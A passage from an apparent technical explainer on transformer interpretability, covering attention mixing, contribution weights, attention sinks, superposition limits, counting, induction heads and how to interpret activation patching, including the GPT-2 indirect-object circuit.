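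A two-dimensional vector also can't distinguish every mixture of three names. If Alice's vector is (1, 0), Bob's is (0, 1) and Carol's is (0.5, 0.5), an equal blend of Alice and Bob is identical to a copy of Carol.

A blend can also preserve every item but lose the information about which items belong together. Suppose each source's stream is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p, and the OV map preserves both. With equal weights on Alice at position 1 and Bob at position 2, the head writes ½(e_Alice + p_1 + e_Bob + p_2). If the two names swapped positions, it would write the same vector. A later layer could recover both names and both positions, but not which name was at which position. Unequal weights would avoid this, because the name with the larger weight would belong to the position with the larger weight.

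### Contribution weights

Attention weights alone don't show whether the vectors in a mixture reinforce or cancel each other. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) compares attention weights with two other measures of a source's influence. One multiplies the attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, and the other uses the distance between that vector and the head's output. Both measures are unsigned, so they can't show that one source's vector partly cancels the others.

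*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) proposes a signed measure. If source j had all the weight, the head would write u_j = W_O W_V x_j. At destination i, it actually writes o_i = Σ_j A_ij u_j. The measure follows from these definitions in three steps.

1. Take the dot product of both sides with o_i. This gives |o_i|² = Σ_j A_ij (o_i · u_j).
2. Divide by |o_i|². The terms on the right now sum to 1, and the term for source j is its *contribution weight*, c_ij.
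3. Write the dot product as the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between them:

c_ij = A_ij × (|u_j| / |o_i|) × cos(o_i, u_j)

The contribution weight is therefore the product of the attention weight, the relative length of the source's vector, and that vector's alignment with the output. In the toy example, attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give contribution weights of about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. In the opposed case from the table above, Alice's contribution weight is 1.4 and Bob's is −0.4.

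A contribution weight measures a source's share of the output, not how easily a later layer can recover that source's information. In the toy example, Bob contributes only 7% of the output, yet a later layer can read his number exactly.

Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They scored each token by the average size of its contribution to later positions, this time relative to the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Then they removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens by setting their value vectors to zero. If the measure is good, removing high-scoring tokens should damage the model's predictions a lot, and removing low-scoring tokens should damage them little. On maths problems from GSM8K, contribution weights did better than attention weights and two length-based measures in every model and at every removal rate.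 The largest improvement came from including direction. Results on ordinary web text were similar, with one notable exception when they removed high-scoring tokens from DeepSeek-7B.

These comparisons exclude attention sinks. When Cunningham and Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once. They interpret this as a failure of attention weights, which rank tokens with little meaning as the most important, but the test counts greater damage from removing top-ranked tokens as evidence for a measure. The test therefore supports contribution weights as a measure of which ordinary tokens matter, not of everything the model needs.

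They also used entropy to measure how concentrated the weights are in LLaMA-8B. Entropy can be converted into an effective number of sources, which is the number of equally weighted sources that would have the same entropy. The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm, which the published formula doesn't specify. The usual software defaults to the natural logarithm, so the third column is more likely to be right than the fourth.

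| | Entropy | Sources, if natural log | Sources, if base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all tokens | 1.21 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Attention, first token excluded | 2.61 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Contributions, all tokens | 1.79 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Contributions, first token excluded | 2.27 | 9.7 | 4.8 |

Attention looks concentrated on three or four sources mainly because the first token gets so much of it. Attention among the other tokens is much more spread out, and contributions are somewhat less spread out than attention. The entropies are averaged over heads and positions, so they combine heads that nearly copy with heads that blend dozens of sources.

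### Attention sinks

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, and 0.1 to Alice. The head then writes about (0.1, 0, 0) into the last three places of the toy stream. This is a faint copy of Alice, not a mixture, because it points in the same direction as a full copy and is a tenth as long. Alice's contribution weight is close to 1, although her attention weight is 0.1.

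Attention sinks like this one are common in trained models. By Cunningham and Cirone's figures, the first token in LLaMA-8B gets 71% of the attention on average but makes only 14% of the contribution. (They give exactly the same figures for LLaMA-3B, so one set may be a mistake. For LLaMA-1B, the figures are 63% and 24%.)

The usual explanation is that a head must put its attention somewhere even when it has nothing useful to write. The first token is convenient because every later position can read it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens, but that it still gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that value vectors at the sink are 3 to 10 times shorter than typical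 ones across a range of models.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the sink's stable key to a few extremely large numbers in its residual stream. These numbers dominate the vector after normalisation, so the key hardly varies from text to text and heads can use it as a default. On this account, the sink is a passive place to put unneeded attention. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), a built-in alternative in OpenAI's gpt-oss serves the same purpose. Each head learns an extra score that enters the softmax but belongs to no token, so the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than 1.

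Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* why a model benefits from heads that write so little. Each blend makes the streams at different positions more alike, and over many layers this *over-mixing* could leave them nearly indistinguishable. The researchers derive an upper limit on how much a small change to one token's embedding can affect the final stream at another position. The limit is a sum over all the paths from one position to the other, and each path contributes in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. Three reads at a weight of 0.1 each give a product of only 0.001, so a sink slows mixing by taking most of the weight at every step and leaving little for other positions.

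Their evidence comes from several models.

- **Gemma 7B.** Changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the streams at other positions far more when the researchers removed the special token that begins every text. One head in the first layer attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning token, which has the shortest value vector.
- **Llama 3.1.** The share of heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 rises with model size, from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.
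- **Small models trained from scratch.** Sinks were nearly absent in models trained on texts of 128 tokens and much more common in models trained on longer texts, as the over-mixing account predicts.

The removal experiment is harder to interpret than the training runs. Removing the beginning token from a small model trained with it always in first place raised the model's loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The model was then malfunctioning generally, so a word change might spread further for reasons other than faster mixing.

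### Do sinks suppress other content?

Cunningham and Cirone propose that sinks, besides absorbing attention, cancel the drift that builds up when a head gives many irrelevant tokens a little weight each. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point in a shared direction, with an average pairwise cosine of about 0.2. The sink's value vector points slightly the other way, with a cosine of about −0.2.

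This drift can be large. An equal blend of 1,000 vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.03 if they are all at right angles to each other, but 0.45 if the cosine between any two is 0.2, because the part they share doesn't average out.

To see what the sink does to this blend, let α be the sink's attention weight, s its vector, κ the length of the blend of all the other tokens, and γ the dot product of s with that blend. The length of the head's output is then given by

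|o|² = α²|s|² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

Suppose the sink's vector has a length of 0.2 and the cosines are as measured, so that κ is 0.45 and γ is −0.04. The output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.75, not 1. At a weight of 0.83, the sink cancels the shared direction completely, and what remains is mostly the part of the sink's vector at right angles to that direction.

Cunningham and Cirone found minima of this kind, at sink weights well below 1, and present them as evidence against purely passive sinks. But the formula gives such a minimum even if the sink doesn't oppose the other tokens. With γ at 0, the output in this example is shortest at a sink weight of 0.83. Opposition reduces the minimum length from 0.18 to 0.14. The measured cosines are therefore better evidence of opposition than the existence of a minimum.

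In a more direct experiment, gradually shrinking the sink's value vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30, while leaving the attention weights alone, made the model's predictions steadily worse. So the sink's value vector matters, which is a problem for the view that it is just a small leftover. It may matter because it opposes the other value vectors, but the model may also rely on it as a constant that later layers expect. A sharper test would remove only the opposing part.

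They also found that without the sink's vector, weak outputs fell within the range of directions typical of ordinary tokens. This is almost guaranteed, because the remaining output is an average of those tokens' vectors.

The passive account may be right about some heads and the active account about others. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks with near-zero values, which let a head write almost nothing, from *broadcast* sinks, whose value vectors are as long as those of ordinary tokens and which distribute content to many positions. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to a broadcast sink writes a strong copy of the sink's content. Both kinds of sink can limit over-mixing, because attention to the sink leaves less for other tokens.

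### How many sources one mixture can hold

Suppose a head blends k tokens with equal weights, and a later layer has to identify those tokens. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) analyses a closely related problem, in which each token has a random code vector.

Let the codes have length 1 and d numbers each. The later layer scores every token in the vocabulary by the dot product of its code with the blend. A token that is in the blend gets 1/k from its own code. Each code in the blend also adds random interference, because two random codes aren't exactly at right angles. Their dot product has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so for a token that isn't in the blend, the k interfering terms, each with a weight of 1/k, have a combined standard deviation of 1/√(kd). Dividing the signal by this noise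 gives

signal-to-noise ratio = (1/k) / (1/√(kd)) = √(d/k)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, some token that isn't in the mixture will score highly by chance. The highest of 50,000 random scores is roughly √(2 ln 50,000), or 4.65, standard deviations above zero. With d = 128, the length of a value vector in Llama-2-7b, the signal exceeds this as long as k is below about 5.9. So a later layer can tell apart about five or six tokens in a mixture.

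Frady and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that a token in the blend outscores every competitor. For d = 128 and 50,000 tokens, it gives approximately these results:

| Tokens in the blend | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of identifying each one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 99% |
| 4 | 5.7 | 92% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 79% |
| 6 | 4.6 | 65% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 42% |

"Five or six" is therefore a generous limit. A later layer would identify all five tokens in a blend of five only about a third of the time. The limit fits another of their results, that a superposition of random codes can hold about half a bit per number. At that rate, 128 numbers can hold 64 bits. Identifying one token out of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so there is room for about four tokens.

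The estimate assumes independent random codes, equal weights and a single round of scoring. In trained models, related words probably have similar vectors, which makes them harder to tell apart. But context often rules out most of the vocabulary, and with only 100 plausible candidates, the destination could recover about 14 tokens by the same rule.

Unequal weights make the strongest token easier to identify and the others harder. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on random codes of 128 numbers, Alice's ratio is 10.8 and Bob's is only 3.1. A model could raise Bob's ratio to 10.1 by first identifying Alice and subtracting her contribution, but that takes more layers.

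The estimate also covers only one head. A layer with 32 heads writes 32 mixtures, which may hold information from different tokens. But they all share one residual stream with everything else at that position.

### Information that exists and information a later layer can use

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different residual streams at the last token, so in principle that one stream identifies the whole prompt. (A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs.) The result seems to contradict all of the above. The proof has three main steps.

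1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final streams is a very smooth function of the model's parameters. A function of this type (a real-analytic one) is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter settings with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
2. The function isn't zero everywhere, because at least one setting separates the two prompts. If they first differ at position 7, for example, a head at the last position can attend almost entirely to position 7 and copy its token.
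3. Random initialisation therefore has a probability of zero of making the two prompts collide, and gradient descent can't squeeze the possible settings onto a set with no volume. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once.

The proof holds even when a head blends many sources, because it concerns only whether two streams are exactly equal. In the earlier example, W_V adds the first two numbers of the stream, so Alice and Bob both give a value of 1. After a tiny random change to W_V, Alice might give 1 and Bob 1.000001. The head would then be injective on the two names, but a later layer would have to magnify the difference a million times to use it.

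Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the final-token streams of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, both well above the collision threshold of 0.000001. These tests don't show whether the model responds to the differences.

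SIPIT, the algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues use to recover prompts, reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 small without an error. However, it uses the streams at all positions. Starting at the first position, it tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed stream, then moves to the next position with the earlier tokens already known. It therefore only has to recover each token from the stream at the position where that token entered the model. Recovering the prompt efficiently from the last stream alone would test recovery from a mixture, but they leave that to future work.

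Later work has measured how far apart the streams of different prompts are. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) also found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, at full precision or after rounding the streams to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions in the deepest layers. In the hardest cases, the distance between two streams per differing token shrank as prompts got longer. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) connects a similar loss of separation to failures on simple copying and counting tasks.

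Injectivity does change how we should interpret failed probes, such as those in the research on token erasure. If a probe can't find "ort" in the stream at the end of "northeastern", the theorem implies that a trace of it almost certainly remains. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information isn't why probes fail. That is right for an observer with unlimited precision and computing time. But a later head has only a fixed linear map with a small output, and an MLP has only one round of neurons, so neither can use a sufficiently faint trace. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly counts a model as invertible only if someone can actually find the inverse.

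It is still unclear how much of the recoverable information a model uses. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls it an open question how the recoverable signal relates to the directions a model uses for prediction.

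## What models compute by averaging, and the errors it causes

Blending makes individual sources harder to recover, but for some tasks the proportions of the blend provide the information needed. A head can use them to compute the current token's position in the text, how often a word has occurred, or what usually comes next.

### Position from a marked first token

Suppose the first token has a marker with a value of 1 along one direction in the residual stream, and every other token has a 0 there. If a head at position n gives a weight of 1/n to each position it can read, and its OV map passes on only the marker, it writes the marker at a strength of 1/n. A later layer can then recover the position by taking the reciprocal. The head doesn't need information about the order of the tokens, because the causal mask limits how many it can read.

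Neighbouring positions become hard to tell apart as n grows, because their strengths differ by only 1/(n(n + 1)). The last column shows which positions remain possible if other content shifts the strength by up to 0.001:

| Position | Marker strength | Drop at the next position | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 91 to 111 |

A small error ε in the strength causes an error of about n²ε in the position, so the strength must be a hundred times more precise for a position ten times further along.

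GPT-2 small probably uses this method too, even though it has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and so shouldn't need to. Its sharpest previous-token head, L4H11, normally gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share the same vector, hardly affects this head. Its precise information about position must therefore come from somewhere else, probably from a set of heads in the first layers that attend roughly equally to all earlier tokens, since what they write depends on how many tokens there are.

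When the model runs on one word repeated 1,024 times, the streams can differ only because of their positions, which shows what the early layers add. Averaging these differences in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly disrupts L2H2, a weaker previous-token head. L2H2 scores later positions higher but gives a lower score to any token that matches the current one. The mask removes future tokens and the lower score rules out the current one, so the previous token scores highest. L4H11 seems to combine the signals of several such heads, which would explain why it has trouble when the same token occurs twice in a row.

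The role of equal averaging is less certain. Preventing every fifth position from reading its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts L4H11's attention, even with the position vectors intact. But this also blocks the early previous-token heads, so it doesn't show how much L4H11 depends on the heads that average.

### Counting

Averaging also limits counting. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses two ways for a one-layer transformer to count how often the last token occurs in a text.

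In the *histogram* method, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction and a head attends equally to the whole text. For "Alice Bob Alice to", the head in the toy example would write (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). These are frequencies, which would stay the same if the whole text were repeated, so the model also needs the text's length to compute counts. The method works perfectly only if the stream has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. If the vocabulary has at least twice as many tokens as the stream has dimensions, some texts of length n cause an error that grows at least as fast as √n.

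The other method, *CountAttend*, needs far fewer dimensions. The head at the last token attends only to tokens identical to it, including itself. If there are c of them, each gets a weight of 1/c, so the head copies a marker on the last token at 1/c of its strength. An MLP then has to take the reciprocal to get c. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the number of neurons this requires grows in proportion to the length of the text, because large counts produce nearly identical strengths.

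Yehudai and colleagues also trained small models with 16 to 64 dimensions. Errors rose steadily with vocabulary size, and once the vocabulary was well above the number of dimensions, the models did no better than guessing the average count. Extra layers and heads only delayed this. Four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters also made larger errors on longer texts, though Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did much better than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The team attributes this gap to training on code, maths and synthetic data, but the models differ in other ways too.

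*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes counting errors to routing, meaning that a model may represent the count internally but fail to get it to the output. Wrong answers alone therefore don't show that the count has become too weak to read.

An attention sink can make counts easier to read. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how heads count the characters since the last line break, and describes a simplified version that counts tokens. Each token since the break gets a fixed attention weight α, and the line break, which acts as the sink, gets the remaining 1 − αj after j tokens. The line break's weight falls by α with each token, so counts of 99 and 100 are as easy to distinguish as 4 and 5, but the method works only up to 1/α tokens.

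Softmax can approximate this if the line break scores well above every other token. With a logit gap of 4.6, the line break's attention weight falls by 0.0025 between 100 and 101 tokens, about 25 times the drop under equal attention. The heads in the study use the line break as a sink, each over a different range, so together they can cover longer lines.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found a simpler example in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where one feature in a head's output tends to be stronger when "games" has appeared several times. They also found that irrelevant tokens can weaken a feature by taking attention away from the relevant ones. For example, a feature that responds to the ends of web addresses becomes weaker if "twitter" appears in the text. When they added one to four copies of such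 tokens to the start of texts, the affected features weakened further with each copy.

### Estimating what comes next

An induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and copies them. Suppose the current token is "Alice", which has already occurred four times, followed by "Bob" three times and "Carol" once. If the head attends equally to the four continuations, it writes 0.75 of Bob and 0.25 of Carol, matching their frequencies. A head with one-hot attention would copy just one continuation and lose the frequencies.

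In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a task that requires this. Each training text came from a different, randomly chosen *Markov chain*, a process in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Most chains had two or three possible tokens. Because the probabilities changed with every text, the model couldn't memorise them and had to estimate them from the text so far.

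The trained two-layer models made close to the best possible predictions. They used the usual induction circuit, in which the second head attends to all the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Edelman and colleagues call this a *statistical induction head*.

The models learned this in stages. They first gave every token the same probability, then used each token's overall frequency in the text, and then quickly switched to how often each token had followed the current one. The middle stage seems to have slowed learning. Models trained on chains where overall frequencies didn't help learned the full solution faster, even when tested on the original task.

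The model still has to turn the frequencies in the blend into a prediction. If it used 0.75, 0.25 and 0 directly as logits for Bob, Carol and Alice, the final softmax would give Bob only 48%. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) points out that a later MLP can convert the blend into log-probabilities, which softmax turns back into the original frequencies.

Even the exact frequencies aren't the best estimate in a short text. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one imaginary occurrence of each continuation to the counts. Bob then gets (3 + 1)/(4 + 3), or 57%, Carol gets 29%, and Alice, who has never followed "Alice", gets 14%.

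A head can make this correction by attending to the special token that begins every text. Suppose this token has a value vector of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and gets three times the weight of each match, which requires a score only 1.1 higher. The blend is then exactly the corrected estimate. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, found that transformers trained on Markov chains use the first token this way, which is another case of a sink contributing content.

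D'Angelo and colleagues also studied chains in which the next token depends on several previous ones. If it depends on two, an earlier position may match both or only one. Because softmax never gives an earlier position a weight of exactly zero, partial matches contribute too, with weights that fall exponentially as the overlap shrinks. If each matching token adds 2 to the score, a full match counts 7.4 times as much as a match on one token. Using partial matches helps when full matches are rare, and in those settings the trained models did at least as well as standard methods based on counting.

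These are small models on artificial tasks. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a similar result in which transformers trained on random formal languages also used frequencies from the text.

### Old values that stay readable

Averaging all the matches is a mistake if only the latest one is correct. Suppose Alice orders beer, then changes her order to tea and later to coffee. The later orders don't alter the streams at "beer" and "tea", so a head that attends to Alice's drinks can still read all three. If all three get the same score, coffee gets a third of the weight. With 400 drinks, the latest would get 1/400.

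Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models on this kind of problem. They borrowed the term *proactive interference* from psychology, where it means that older memories disrupt the recall of newer ones. Each prompt gave between 3 and 400 values in succession to each of 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform". Updates to different keys were mixed together, and the model had to report each key's latest value.

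Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. Medium-sized models started at 100% and nearly all fell to 0% by 400 updates, while the largest group still did fairly well. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the latest update. As the updates increased, the wrong answers came from further back, and some were values that had never appeared in the prompt.

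*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes this to attention, claiming that outdated entries in the cache outweigh the current one "through sheer numerical mass". The softmax formula does give a similar curve. If the latest value's score is 4 higher than each of the others, it gets 96% of the weight among 3 values, 53% among 50 and 12% among 400.

But a weight of 12% wouldn't necessarily cause an error, because the latest value would still have 55 times the weight of any single old one. A later layer that picked out the strongest value would still produce the correct answer. Blending would cause errors if the gap were much smaller, or if the old values had enough in common to reinforce each other. Giving the top score to an old value would also cause errors, but mainly through poor selection rather than blending.

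Another of Wang and Sun's experiments is hard to explain by dilution. They kept the number of updates and the length of the list fixed and changed only how many keys the prompt asked about. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100% when asked about two keys and below 5% when asked about all 46. Wang and Sun conclude that length isn't the cause. But the number of old values per key didn't change either, so a head looking up any one key had the same number of competing values in both cases. Having to produce many answers must cause some of the difficulty.

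Telling a model to forget the earlier updates to a key made little difference, and its errors then clustered just before that instruction. A fake exchange near the end of the list did help. In it, a user asked for the current values, an assistant answered, and the user announced a new list. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it had with 30 to 45. The old values were still in the prompt, so the model must have been able to recover the latest ones if it gave the older ones less influence. This suggests that the errors came from selecting the wrong values, but Wang and Sun measured only the models' answers, not their attention.

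Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the test with 39 models and also asked for the first value of each key. As the number of values per key rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94% to 3% on the latest value and from 94% to 25% on the first. Both questions used the same texts, so each target had the same number of competing values. Equal blending would have affected both equally, so the models must treat early and late values differently.

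With 200 or more values per key, the models usually got either more than 85% or less than 5% of the latest values right in each run. Chattaraj and Raj read this as *winner-take-all* attention, in which a head attends almost entirely to one source, sometimes the wrong one. Smooth dilution should produce more results in between. But each run tested many keys at once, so a single mistake about which part of the list to use could also have made nearly all the answers wrong.

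They say that their explanations are post hoc and that they didn't examine attention. The two studies also disagree about the errors. Chattaraj and Raj, who used only three values per key, found that wrong answers came mostly from the start of the list, not from just before the latest value. Values that had never appeared made up less than 1% of their errors. The weakness also varies between transformers. On their summary measure for the latest value, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170 out of about 188, while o1 scored 22.

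### Finding one pair among many

Experiments on *bound entities*, items that a text links together, show in more detail how a model selects a source. In the lookback experiments, where each story had only two drinks, a model found a drink through a reference to its place in the story's order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups of bound entities and found that models combine this reference with two others.

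They used activation patching on pairs of prompts. Take these two:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Second prompt:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers took the stream at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the original run. The new output shows which reference the stream contained:

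| Type of reference | What it picks out | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The token "pie" itself | pie |
| None of these | Tim's drink, as before | tea |

The reflexive reference is needed because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" can't hold a copy of "tea", which comes later, so a question about who loves tea can't find "Tim" by looking for a position marked with "tea". An earlier step has to fetch a reference to "Tim". To check that this step fetched a reference and not the answer itself, the researchers used a second prompt whose answer was absent from the original. Patching at the same layer no longer produced that answer, but patching one layer later did.

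The positional reference worked well at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the outputs, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. A simple formula with a broad peak for position and a sharp peak for each of the other two references reproduced the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Making the position peak sharp too lowered the similarity to 0.85. A sharp peak for position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). These figures are for Gemma 2 2B, but the researchers found the same mix of references in nine models with up to 72 billion parameters.

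The broad peak could come from a head blending neighbouring groups, but it could also come from averaging. The formula describes averages over 150 pairs of prompts for each combination of references. If a head picked a single group each time but was sometimes off by one or two, the average would look just as broad. The patching shows that information in the last token's stream controls which group the model selects, but not how the attention weights were distributed in any one run.

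The results suggest why repeated updates are difficult. When every name occurs once, a model can use the name to find the right item even if its information about position is vague. In Wang and Sun's lists, the old values have the same key as the latest one, so the key can't single out the latest value and the model has to rely on order. One could test this explanation by forcing the heads that retrieve the value to attend only to the latest one. If accuracy recovered, the original attention weights would be the cause of the errors. Weights recorded before the intervention would then show whether the heads had been blending the old values with the latest one or reading a single wrong value.

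## Why experiments seem to show movement: the name mover heads

Activation patching can make a copy look like a move. Researchers replace the residual stream at one position before one layer, check whether the model's answer changes, and repeat this for every position and layer. On a typical map of the results, the effect appears at one token in the early layers and then jumps to a later token, as if information had left the first token and arrived at the second.

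### Patching the toy example

Suppose a model has four layers, and only one head matters. In layer 3, this head at "to" reads the first token of the text with a weight of 1. The model then outputs whichever name the last three numbers at "to" record. It outputs "Alice" for the text "Alice Bob to" and "Bob" for a second text, "Bob Bob to". The table gives the output for the first text when one stream comes from the second text instead:

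| Stream replaced | Before layer 1 | Before layer 2 | Before layer 3 | Before layer 4 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Bob | Bob | Bob | Alice | Alice |
| Second token | Alice | Alice | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| "to" | Alice | Alice | Alice | Bob | Bob |

At layer 3, the effect of patching shifts from the first token, "Alice", to the token "to". But in the unpatched run, the stream at "Alice" is (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) in every column. Replacing it after layer 3 has no effect because no later head reads it.

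The table would be identical if the head had moved Alice and wiped her position. After layer 3, the first token's stream would be all zeros for both texts, so swapping one for the other would change nothing. A blend also gives the same table. With weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the last three numbers at "to" are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the first text and (0, 0.9, 0.1) for the second, so the strongest name is still Alice in the first and Bob in the second. This kind of map shows which streams the answer still depends on, but not where the content is, so it can't distinguish between copying, moving and blending.

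Some jump is also inevitable whenever the answer depends on an earlier token. Replacing that token's stream before layer 1 is the same as giving the model the second text, so it has the full effect. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final position alone, so replacing the stream at any other position has no effect. Somewhere between those layers, the effect has to pass from the earlier token's position to the final one. The experiment shows which layers this happens in and which other positions, if any, the effect passes through.

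The map also depends on which output the researchers measure. If a head at a later token read from Alice's position in layer 4, patching that position before layer 4 would change the prediction at the later token, although it would no longer change the prediction at "to".

### What a missing effect means

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The paper concludes that if a patch from the first run into the second leaves the answer unchanged, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". The toy example is a counterexample, because after layer 3 Alice is still encoded at her own position, yet patching that position has no effect.

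A patch can also fail for reasons unrelated to when a head reads. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching, which often give different results. *Noising* puts a vector from a run with the wrong answer into a run with the right one, and tests whether the original vector was necessary. *Denoising* does the reverse, and tests whether the right vector is sufficient to restore the answer.

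Suppose two positions hold the name "Alice", and the model outputs "Alice" if either of them does. Noising just one of them doesn't change the output, even though the model reads both. Denoising either one restores the answer.

Denoising can also miss content. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds only to the two words together. If researchers run the model on two random words and patch in the head's output from "Nobel Peace", the stream contains a copy of "Nobel", but it has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. The lookback experiments showed a similar effect in a real model. In some layers, patching either of two matching copies did nothing, but patching both changed the answer.

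A successful patch is also easy to overinterpret. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) illustrate the method with a text that mentions Mary and a second version that replaces her with Anne. If restoring Mary's version of the stream at some layer brings back the answer "Mary", they conclude that attention in that layer is "responsible for moving the name information". But restoring the stream at Mary's own position before the first layer would also bring back "Mary", before any head has read anything. One successful patch shows only that later layers can produce the answer from that stream. To find the layer where a head reads the name, researchers need to see the patch's effect fade at the name's position and appear at the destination across the same layer.

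### The indirect-object task

The best-known heads with "mover" in their name come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A model can find it by listing the names in the sentence, discarding any that occur twice and outputting the one that remains.

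The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 on average, and gave "Mary" an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on this task, measured an accuracy of 79.7%. That is compatible with the 99.3% if the audit counted an answer as correct only when "Mary" beat every other token, not just "John".

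To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used *path patching*, which replaces what one head sends to chosen later components and leaves its other effects alone. The replacement came from a sentence with three unrelated names. They started from the logits and worked backwards, and ended up with 26 heads in seven groups. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* read the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Previous-token heads and induction heads supply much the same signal by another route.
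2. At "to", four *S-inhibition heads* in layers 7 and 8 read this signal from the second "John" (S stands for the subject, John). They give that position an average attention weight of 0.51.
3. The signal becomes part of the queries of three *name mover heads* in layers 9 and 10, also at "to". It steers their attention away from "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary" and write her name in a form that raises its logit.

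The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a position rather than a name. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the signal had the right position for the first "John" but a random name, the average logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When it had the right name but the wrong position, the difference fell to −0.99, meaning that "John" had the higher logit on average. The paper describes this as heads communicating by pointers, which pass on the location of a piece of information instead of copying it.

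If the circuit works by rejecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%.

### A map that never shows Mary

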